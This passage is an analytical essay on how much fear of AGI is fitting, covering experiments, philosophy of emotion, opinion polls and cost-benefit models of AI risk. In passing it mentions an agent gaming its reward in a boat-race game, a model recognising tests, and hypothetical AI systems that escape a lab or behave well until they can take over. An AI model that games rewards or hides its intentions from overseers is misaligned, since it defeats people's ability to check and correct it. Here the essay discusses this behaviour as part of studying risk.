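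Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) describes their three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would see different content in the same tone. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

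In the first and third experiments, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than concern about extinction in every group.

One exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they ran, and the effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

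So the simple version of the distraction argument is probably wrong, because people can worry about two things at once, at least during a survey lasting a few minutes. But parliamentary time, research money and newspaper space are limited in a way that readers' worry is not. A minister who spends a year on a treaty about superintelligence has a year less for rules on automated hiring, and experiments with headlines can't measure that tradeoff.

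Alarming language may also fail to achieve what its users want. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This is useful to campaigners, but it also matters to anyone judging whether the danger is real, because people will tend to discount extinction for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence.

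Vivid stories can also lead people to overrate a risk. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, one scholar says that the thought experiments about superintelligence are wonderful stories and very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk. A slow loss of bargaining power over thirty years is less dramatic but could be a more probable route to a bad outcome. Someone who discounts only what sounds like science fiction would not discount that possibility.

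## When is fear of AGI fitting?

Two people can agree that AI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, yet one feels sick with dread and the other feels nothing. One of these reactions may be a mistake, but to say which, we need to know what makes an emotion fitting.

### Fitting, useful and admirable

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in 2000 that people confuse several meanings of "appropriate". In one sense, an emotion is appropriate if it is fitting, meaning that it presents its object accurately. Fritz, in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, gives the example of someone who envies a rival's promotion and still feels envious after learning that the rival didn't get it. The envy is fitting at first but not later, whether or not it is ever useful. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, which Blatter, in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, takes to mean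 that the object will probably or possibly harm something of value.

Fear can fit without being useful or admirable. A nurse's fear of a patient with a deadly infection fits because the infection could kill her, but it may make her clumsy and hurt the patient's feelings. Fear can also be useful without fitting. If parents tell a child that a monster lives in the pond, the child's fear doesn't fit, because there is no monster, but it may prevent a drowning. An emotion can also be admirable without fitting. *Rational Sentimentalism* (Olson 2023) takes an example from D'Arms and Jacobson's book of the same name, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. Guilt doesn't fit, since he did nothing wrong, but we think better of him for feeling it.

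Some reasons for having an attitude have nothing to do with whether it is fitting. *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a demon who threatens to punish you unless you desire a cup of mud. The threat gives you an excellent reason to want the mud, but it doesn't make the mud any better.

People often give reasons of this kind when they argue about AGI. A campaigner may say that governments won't act unless voters are afraid, and an investor may say that fear will hold back a valuable technology. Both could be right, but neither has told us how dangerous AGI is. Someone else may call fear of extinction self-indulgent when AI already harms people. That may be a fair moral criticism, but to infer from it that the danger is small would be to commit what D'Arms and Jacobson call the moralistic fallacy.

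An emotion can also have the right object but the wrong strength. Fritz imagines learning of a significant chance of a massive ecological disaster and feeling only the twinge he gets when his niece might stub her toe. His reaction would be too weak, just as terror of a harmless insect is too strong. Sceptics usually accuse worried people of feeling too much about AGI, but feeling too little would be the same kind of error.

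Fritz judges an emotion against the evidence a person has at the time. Worry about AGI in 2026 may still have been fitting even if AGI turns out to be harmless, just as it is fitting to worry about a lump before a doctor finds that it is benign.

### Fear or anxiety?

A hiker who meets a bear feels fear, while one who hears something large moving outside the tent feels anxiety. Kurth, in *The Anxious Mind*, describes anxiety as an unpleasant response to uncertainty about threats or challenges. Frightened people try to escape the threat by running, freezing, or kicking and shouting, whereas anxious people tend to look for information, think things over and make more cautious decisions.

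Trepidation about AGI is mostly a response to an uncertain threat, like hearing a noise outside your tent. Nobody knows whether AGI will be dangerous, when it will arrive or which of several routes to catastrophe is most likely, so there is no definite danger to escape. Fear would make more sense for an engineer watching a particular AI system copy itself out of a laboratory. For everyone else, the natural response is to find out more and take some precautions.

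According to what Fritz calls the Simple View, anxiety is fitting whenever an outcome would be bad and the evidence leaves open whether it will happen, even if the chance is very small. In one of his examples, somebody has put your name on a slip of paper and mixed it with 999 blank ones. If your slip is drawn, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Most people would agree that some anxiety is fitting here. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. That is slightly higher than one in 1,000, and the outcome would be far worse than three months in solitary confinement. So some anxiety about AGI is fitting even on the sceptics' figure.

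Showing that anxiety about AGI is fitting does not show that it deserves more attention than many other things, because anxiety about cancer, a new war, identity theft and car accidents is fitting for the same reason. Fritz accepts that these other anxieties are fitting. He thinks we fall short of a standard whenever we feel nothing about such possibilities, so everyone falls short all the time. He excludes only possibilities we can reasonably dismiss, such as being murdered by Bigfoot tonight.

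We have no unit for measuring how much anxiety is fitting. It can't be strictly proportional to the harm, since no one can feel eight billion times as worried about humanity as about one stranger. But we can compare cases. Fritz describes watching, from behind an unbreakable barrier, a child play with a toy that has a 5% chance of blinding the child in one eye. He thinks it would be a failing to feel nothing while watching. A person who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe should presumably feel at least as much when they think about it.

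### Clark's dark bedroom

Jack Clark of Anthropic made the best-known case for being afraid in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech at a conference in Berkeley in October 2025. He recalls seeing shapes in his bedroom as a child and fearing that they were creatures. When he turned on the light, they were clothes on a chair, a bookshelf or a lampshade. With AI, he says, we turn on the light and find "true creatures". He says he is "deeply afraid" but also optimistic that people can make AI work for them.

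Clark's main evidence is that developers don't fully understand the systems they make. He compares training an AI system to growing something, because the result is more complex than anything its makers could have designed. In 2016 he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, wrote about an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. The system learned to score more by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly while the boat caught fire, and it never finished the race. Clark thinks developers of language models still have this alignment problem.

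Clark was also struck by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved as if it knew it was an AI system in a test more often than an earlier Anthropic model did. The journalist Ingram reports in *Should we be afraid of AI?* that the new model scored about 12% for this "situational awareness", and the earlier one less than 4%. Clark says his argument doesn't depend on whether the system is really self-aware. He is scared because something very complicated is happening inside it that nobody can fully explain or predict.

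All this supports the claim that people understand AI poorly, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI is. A child who turns on the light might find a cat, which is real and hard to predict but harmless. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing exactly how they worked, and learned from experience which doses were safe. Clark doesn't estimate how much harm AI might do or how likely that harm is. Poor understanding is a good reason for people to become less sure, whether they were sure that AI is safe or sure of disaster.

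Clark also says that "you are guaranteed to lose if you believe the creature isn't real". This is true only if the creature is both real and dangerous, so it can't help establish either. It resembles the demon's threat about the mud because it concerns what will happen to people who don't believe, not whether the belief is correct.

If nobody can explain or predict what AI systems do, the room is still fairly dark, though his story also suggests that the light is already on. Anxiety therefore fits his evidence better than fear does. His proposals suit anxiety as well, because they are ways of finding out how bad the problem is. He wants the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and publish details of misaligned systems.

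David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to Clark by accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Ingram. Like LeCun's similar charge in 2023, this is a claim about motive, so it doesn't show that Clark's fear is unfitting.

Others objected to the word "creature". Ingram quotes an X user who said that language models do exactly what engineers design them to do, which is to predict the next piece of text, and that nobody calls air travel or stock markets mystical because they are complex. The critic is right that "creature" adds no evidence, and the word also makes people imagine an animal that hunts them. But stock markets are a poor example for reassuring people, because they crash without warning even though people built them and nothing about them is supernatural. And the system in the boat race did exactly what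 its score rewarded, which was not what its makers wanted.

### Why felt fear is a poor gauge

Even people with good evidence tend to feel the wrong amount of fear. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that two factors largely explain how risky a hazard seems to the public. One is dread, which is strongest when people can't control a hazard, didn't choose it and think it could kill many at once. The other is unfamiliarity, which is strongest when a hazard is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. In one of his studies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it twentieth, and their rankings were closer to the number of deaths each activity or technology caused.

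Superintelligence scores high on both factors. It is new, hardly anyone chose it, and people worry that it could kill everyone, so we should expect it to frighten people more than an equally deadly but familiar danger would. But the AI most people know is a chatbot, which they chose to use and can close at any time. People who picture a chatbot when asked about AI will probably feel too little fear.

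The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes another distortion, which he calls probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. In an experiment he cites, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Someone whose fear of AGI works this way will be too afraid if the true chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and not afraid enough if it is 90%.

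Numbness to large numbers makes people fear AGI less. In a study from the early 1990s, researchers asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to have imagined one oil-soaked bird and said what they would pay to save it. Similarly, the death of eight billion people doesn't feel a thousand times worse than the death of eight million, and may hardly feel worse at all.

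Nobody can calculate whether these errors cancel out, so a person can't work out how dangerous AGI is from how frightened they are.

### The missing mood

Most Americans say that AI might destroy humanity. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an essay on the technology blog SmarterArticles, cites an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought this somewhat or very likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, run between 13 and 15 September 2026, in the week after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In that poll, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Altogether, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, including 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60%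 of those who voted for Donald Trump. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue.

The warnings of September 2026 may have made more people believe in the danger, as SmarterArticles infers, but it compares answers to different survey questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably call that a moderate risk without calling extinction "somewhat likely". Pew's surveys are better evidence of a trend. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in mid-2026.

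Few people seem to act on this concern. The largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. That is weak evidence about Americans, since it was in another country and months before the September warnings. Still, 17% of American adults is about 45 million people, so if one in 1,000 of them had marched, there would have been 45,000 marchers. SmarterArticles also notes that AI was missing from the national worries Gallup measured in March 2026, but AI was not among the 16 topics Gallup asked about, so the poll doesn't show how many people worry about it.

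Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that there is "a general missing mood" about the future of AI, according to the proceedings reproduced on openparliament.ca. He was talking about more than extinction. Even if people never lose control, he said, AI companies are trying to "automate automation", which would make all human thinking economically redundant. The companies expect to come close within a few years, though he allowed that it could take ten. He implied that people who believed this would talk about it differently.

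Bourgon may be right that calm about AGI isn't fitting. But people often don't feel the mood that would fit. For example, hardly anyone is anxious enough about nuclear war on an ordinary day, including people who think it quite likely. So calm about AGI isn't good evidence that people underrate AGI in particular.

For many of those who answered the polls, the most likely explanation is that the belief is shallow. Telling a pollster that AI will destroy humanity takes a few seconds and doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. But some of the evidence people give for this explanation is poor. In the YouGov poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, but that is consistent with fearing extinction. Using a chatbot to write one more email won't bring extinction any closer, and plenty of people who worry about the climate still drive to work. The Politico question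 also had no time frame, and a person who expects AI to destroy humanity in 300 years has no reason to stop saving for retirement.

A lack of feeling also doesn't prove a lack of belief. Olson points out that many people who are afraid of flying know that a plane crash is less likely than a car crash. If people can be afraid without a belief that justifies the fear, they can presumably also be calm while sincerely believing they are in danger. Carlsmith has described a gap between his own considered view of AI and what he felt in his gut.

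The gap may be smaller among people who work on AI. According to SmarterArticles, Coxon told the BBC that former colleagues were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at rural property. This is one man's account of other people's plans. Rural property would also be more useful during social breakdown than in a human extinction, so perhaps they feared social breakdown more.

People may also be calm because they think they can do nothing. Clark tells of a relative by marriage, a schoolteacher, who had a nightmare about being stuck in traffic behind a car that wouldn't move. The teacher honked and screamed, but knew that it was a robot car and that nothing could be done. Fritz describes a similar case. Someone you love has just had a dangerous operation that either succeeded completely or did irreparable harm, and you can't find out which for another five minutes. Your anxiety can't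 help anyone, but it is fitting because the outcome matters enormously and you don't know what it is.

Kurth's standard is stricter. He thinks anxiety fits only if you have reason to investigate the threat and reduce your exposure to it. If he is right, people who can do nothing about AGI are not mistaken to stay calm. Fritz replies that the usefulness of anxiety is the wrong kind of reason, because it has no more bearing on whether anxiety fits than a bribe to feel anxious would. Fritz has the better argument, since few of us would tell a person in a hospital waiting room that their anxiety was misplaced because they could do nothing to help.

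But people in waiting rooms are usually very anxious even though they are powerless, so powerlessness is a better explanation for why people don't march about AI than for why they don't worry about it. People also have some power over AI, because although one voter can do almost nothing, the 48% who want a pause could do a great deal together. The same is true of any other political issue.

So calm about AGI is probably an error for some people. Someone who has thought carefully about AGI, gives it a 5% chance of killing everyone within their lifetime and feels nothing even while thinking about it is like a person who watches a child play with a dangerous toy and doesn't care. But it isn't an error to worry briefly when the subject comes up and then go back to making dinner, because the world has far too many dangers for anyone to keep them all in mind.

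### What vivid fear costs

Fear can be fitting and still not be worth having. Anxiety is unpleasant, and Fritz thinks it is worthwhile mainly when we can do something about the danger or protect ourselves from its effects. Anxiety about having left the stove on may send you back to turn it off, and anxiety about the stock market may lead you to spread your investments. Most people have no comparable step to take about AGI. They can vote, write to a politician or learn more, but they don't need to be very anxious to do any of these.

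A student describes the harm done by fearing AI in *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a post for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The student had long accepted on reflection that AI might kill everyone, but then began to feel it over about six months, together with a new fear of death. The student became depressed, lost much of the motivation to work and to help others, put off exams, ran a university group badly and thought less clearly, even about which problems mattered most. The student also examined the arguments about AI more closely and came away with slightly better opinions, but didn't think this made up for the harm.

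This is one person's experience, and people who felt the same fear and coped well may have had less reason to write about it. The student also lists reasons why others might do better, including the student's own history of obsessive rumination and other difficulties at the time. Perhaps most important, the student had always found it easy to act on beliefs without feeling them, so feeling them could add little. Someone who never acts on abstract beliefs might gain more from feeling afraid. But a commenter on the post knew of others whose mental health had suffered from pessimism about AI.

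Paytas (2021), in *Be not afraid*, goes further and argues that it is better to be fearless even when fear would be accurate. In Paytas's view, people can want to avoid a threat without fearing it, and a person without fear has more inner harmony and acts more reliably on their values. We would want this fearlessness in someone who tests dangerous AI systems. It is less convincing as advice for everyone, because many people notice dangers only because they are afraid.

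Others think people have a duty to be afraid. The philosopher Hans Jonas made claims like this in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* points out that they also put pressure on people to feel what their group feels. The student noticed similar pressure among effective altruists, some of whom expect one another to be in touch with their emotions and think a little less of those who refuse. A person in such a group may become frightened partly to belong, just as a person in a company that mocks "doomers" may learn to feel nothing, and neither is then responding to AI. The student thinks people who can already act on their beliefs about the danger needn't try to feel them as well, but doesn't advise anyone to change those beliefs.

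## How should uncertain odds and extreme stakes set the level of concern?

Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, points out that a 10% chance of rain is hardly a reason to carry an umbrella, but a 10% chance of human extinction is far more serious. How much we should give up to avoid a danger depends on both how likely it is and how much we could lose. Governments already weigh both for ordinary dangers such as unsafe roads.

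### The price of a small risk

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra one in 10,000 chance of death on the job in return for $1,000. On average, one of them will die from the added risk, and together they receive $10 million. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It reflects the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, not what anyone would pay to escape certain death. American government agencies use a value of about $10 million.

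At that rate, removing a 0.1% risk of death is worth $10,000 a person, and removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that $100,000 is more than a year of American output per head, which is about $85,000. If the danger were ten years away, the country could spread the cost by paying about 12% of its output each year. Jones compares this with the response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

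The method overstates what people could pay to remove a large risk because it uses the rate for small ones. It values removing a 10% risk at $1 million a person, which most people don't have. As people pay more for safety, they have to give up food and housing rather than just luxuries, so each further dollar hurts more.

But the method may understate what people would demand to *accept* a large risk. Someone who would take $1,000 for a one in 10,000 chance of death might refuse any sum for a 50% chance. This matters for AGI because the companies that build it would impose the risk on people who never agreed to it. The method also counts each death separately, so it leaves out the future generations who would never live if everyone died at once.

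### How much should we spend?

Jones builds a model in which each further sacrifice hurts more than the last. He assumes that if nobody spends anything on safety, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending equal to a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. He counts only people alive today.

On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 7.2% if spending a year's output would remove only a fifth of the removable risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The best level of spending averaged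 8.1%, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

The 15.8% looks much too high by Jones's own starting point. Over ten years it would cost each American about $134,000, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to measure the value of life in *years* of income and the cost of safety in *decades* of income, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. In Jones's test, any spending is worthwhile only if a score combining the value of the lives at stake with the effectiveness of spending exceeds 1. The score is 3 at his baseline, but it falls to 0.3 if we measure both sides in years, and the optimal spending is then zero.

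Money for AI safety might still be well spent. That depends on how much safety a dollar buys, which nobody has measured. Jones's assumption is quite pessimistic about small programmes. It implies that spending 1% of a year's American output (about $290 billion, several times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money) would remove only about a third of 1% of the risk. Researchers in a young field often find the cheap improvements first, and if that is true of AI safety, the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk by much more per dollar than Jones assumes.

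### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits AI might bring. In one version, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The answer depends mainly on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

In Jones's central case, a year of life at average American consumption is worth 6 units of well-being. Infinite wealth would raise this only to 7, because a person who already has enough gains little from having more. The table applies his formula to four futures. The values are in years of present consumption, and later years count for slightly less.

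| Future | Value | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI: 2% growth, 1% of people die each year | 325.0 | – |
| AI raises growth to 10% | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| AI brings infinite wealth at once | 350.0 | 7.1% |
| AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate | 458.0 | 29.0% |

The highest acceptable risk is the one at which people would be equally well off with or without AI. For 10% growth, this is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%. Longer lives matter far more than wealth because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first, whereas extra wealth has diminishing returns.

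The acceptable risk for growth alone rises to 35% if extra wealth loses its value more slowly than in the central case, so that every doubling of income is about equally good. It falls to 1.9% if wealth loses its value faster. Jones also points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and so would reasonably accept more risk than rich people, a difference that a single cutoff for the whole world doesn't show.

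In Jones's model, caring more about future generations can make people accept either less risk or more, depending on what AI does for health. With infinite wealth, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, but rises to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because all the future generations would live longer too. The 91% figure should make us suspicious of the model. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. The model also compares AI now with no AI ever, so it leaves out the option of making AI safer first.

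### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore the available estimates because nobody has a sound way of producing them.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that no past event is similar enough to help. Scientists have never seen an asteroid end a civilisation either, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to work out how often large ones occur and how much damage they would do. There is no comparable theory of how AI progresses or how governments respond to it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates in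 the surveys differ enormously.

Narayanan and Kapoor show why we can't rely on forecasters' track records when the event is rare. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives an answer below 1%. This person would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet on a standard scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show that they were worse than a perfect forecaster, because so few events are that unlikely. So we can't use someone's good record on elections and wars to judge whether their 1% estimate for extinction should be 0.001%.

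They also argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so it has to be able to explain its reasons. A forecaster's 10% estimate does little to explain to a company why it has to stop releasing its models.

These are good reasons to distrust any single number, but a government can often decide without one. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 a person and would remove 1% of whatever risk exists. It is worth the money if the risk is above a break-even level:

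100 ÷ (0.01 × 10,000,000) = 0.001, or 0.1%

So the government only has to judge whether the risk is above 0.1%. It doesn't have to choose between 1% and 20%, because the measure is worthwhile at both. If a measure costs a hundred times as much and works equally well, the break-even level is 10%, and whether it is worthwhile depends on which experts are right. This also fits the political argument, since cheap measures that restrict nobody need less justification than a ban.

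The calculation replaces one unknown with an easier question but adds another unknown, the share of the risk that the measure removes. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argues in the comments that policymakers need to know how much an action would *change* the risk, and that they can't learn that from an overall probability of doom.

A government that rejects the $100 measure because all the estimates are unreliable is still acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, and it has no better evidence for that. If we gave equal weight to risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average would be 3.7%, which is 37 times the lowest estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the equal weights are made up too. But being very unsure about a risk isn't a reason to treat it as small.

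Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They also reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. Another reader objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asks why policies should have to work well if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

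### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Some people give extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it would prevent all future lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is a good enough reason to believe in God. The modern version is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007. In Bostrom's retelling, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to pay, some reward is large enough to make handing over the wallet a good bet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning, although philosophers disagree about what.

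The case for acting on a 10% risk of catastrophe doesn't depend on enormous stakes. Even if we ignored all future people and valued each present life at $100,000 instead of $10 million, removing the risk would still be worth $10,000 a person. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely than 10%.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without giving great weight to the far future. Longtermists, who do give it great weight, have also argued that humanity should do much more to prevent catastrophes. But one of their main arguments implies that people today should make extreme sacrifices for even a small reduction in risk, and no democratic government could adopt that as policy.

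Their approach also suggests a threshold for concern. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a one in ten million risk of death is worth only $1 a person. Below about that level, the case for doing anything costly has to rest on future generations or some other much larger stake, as the mugger's does. We also couldn't tell whether the true chance was one in ten million or one in ten billion. A 0.1% risk is ten thousand times as large as this threshold.

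The argument does look more like a mugging from one person's point of view. If someone gives $1,000 to a research group, the chance that this gift prevents a catastrophe is minute, even if the overall risk is 10%. But the same is true of one person's taxes and national defence. Many small contributions can add up to a large effect, whereas a million people who gave their wallets to the mugger would lose their money and gain nothing.

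### Why not simply avoid the worst case?

Someone who distrusts probabilities might prefer to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of building AGI is human extinction, so this rule seems to forbid it.

But extinction is also the worst outcome of not building AGI. An engineered plague that AGI could have cured might kill everyone, or a careful country might stop and leave a careless one to build AGI first. These outcomes may be less likely, but under the rule we can't take that into account. Sunstein has made the same objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Acting and waiting both carry serious risks, so a rule against taking any serious risk forbids both. People who think the rule gives a clear answer have usually considered the dangers of only one option.

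In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower rule: focus on the worst case only when we have no reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and we care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting, AGI meets the first condition, so their argument could support much more caution than they want.

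AGI fits the condition about gains less well. A healthy person in a rich country might not mind forgoing a larger income, but someone with an incurable disease would care a great deal about a cure, and no cautious option guarantees that person a decent minimum.

The weaker and more useful version of the precautionary principle that governments signed in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures against serious or irreversible damage. This rules out waiting for proof, but somebody must still judge which measures are cost-effective. That requires estimating the probability of the damage, or at least how high it would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile.

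### Would AI pass the limits for other industries?

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangerous workplaces, treats a risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable, as a guideline, for members of the public whom an industry endangers. The limit for workers, who have some choice about the job, is 1 in 1,000. The regulator considers a risk below about 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a company has to keep reducing the risk until further safety would cost grossly more than it was worth.

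Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is over 1% a year, at least 100 times the ceiling for the public. A total risk of 1% over ten years would be ten times the ceiling. Even the superforecasters' 0.4% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below the ceiling but about fifty times the broadly acceptable level. A chemical company that posed that risk would have to show that it had done everything reasonable to reduce it.

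One reason to make the limit for AI stricter is that the ceiling applies to the risk to one person, and regulators are usually much less tolerant of accidents that kill many people together. The Health and Safety Executive suggested that an accident with 50 or more deaths at a single major site should have a chance below 1 in 5,000 a year, but it didn't set a figure for an accident that could kill all eight billion people.

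On the other hand, AGI might cure diseases such as cancer, which a chemical plant can't do. In Jones's model, about 1% of people die each year, a hundred times the public ceiling. If AGI could cut that death rate by a tenth, people could face a yearly risk from AI of ten times the ceiling and live just as long on average. Patients accept operations with a 1% or 2% risk of death for this reason. But each patient consents to the operation, and nobody has asked the public whether it accepts the risk from AGI.

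A regulator would also have trouble enforcing any such limit. An engineer can test a valve thousands of times and calculate how often it fails, but AI companies have no equivalent figure for loss of control. Limits from other industries are therefore more useful for showing how unusual the claimed risks are than for proving that a company has met a standard. If a chemical company's executives said their plant had a 10% chance of killing everyone nearby, no regulator would let it open while the company looked for a better estimate.

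### What too much concern would cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette, because everyone alive will die anyway without some great advance in medicine. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist.

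In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence let medicine keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it would then raise life expectancy even with a 97% risk of death, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. If people gained only 20 years, the risk would have to be below about 33%. Genewein and colleagues warn that even very advanced AI might never cure ageing, and most of the 97% depends on assuming that it would.

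In his more realistic models, Bostrom calculates how long to wait before launching the system while researchers make it safer. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, about 2.5% of them die each year that we wait. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. After one year the chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%, which almost exactly matches the share of people who die that year. Waiting is therefore barely worthwhile, and the best delay is about eight months. If the risk is 5%, a year of research improves the chance of survival by only about 0.5%, so the best choice in his model is to launch at once. If the risk is 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years.

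The model implies that we should launch after those 9.4 years, when the risk of the system killing everyone would have fallen to about 19%. A person who finds that monstrous presumably cares about something the model leaves out, such as future generations or the difference between many separate deaths and the end of humanity. Bostrom acknowledges that his paper covers only some of the relevant considerations. His earlier work showed that if future people count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile to make extinction less likely.

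The average also hides a conflict between generations. By Bostrom's figures, a healthy 20-year-old has only about a 0.07% chance of dying this year. When the risk from AI is 20%, the increase in this person's chance of surviving the launch from waiting a year is about 35 times their risk of dying during the wait. A 90-year-old would be much more likely to die during that year.

Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That description is fair to the paper's results for low risks, but less fair to its results for high risks, where Bostrom recommends delays of several years. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn more from the real system than from weaker ones. This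 plan depends on the company keeping a finished AGI safely in its laboratory. If the system could escape or take control of the company's computers, much of the risk would come before the pause began.

Delay is also more valuable if people learn something from it. Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 10 a year for 20 years but has a 10% chance of doing permanent harm worth 1,000. Adopting it now has an expected value of 200 − 100 = 100. If two years of small trials would reveal whether it is harmful, we lose 20 in benefits but can reject it if it is, so the expected value is 0.9 × 180 = 162. If the trials reveal nothing and we adopt it anyway, the expected value is 180 − 100 = 80.

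Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) concludes that society should adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain, according to Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026). Without regulation, companies will tend to move too fast, since they receive the profits but don't pay for all the harm. The case for delay is stronger when the harm is irreversible, because society can speed up adoption later but may not be able to undo the damage. But trials during a gradual rollout might not reveal the danger of a system that behaves well until it can take over.

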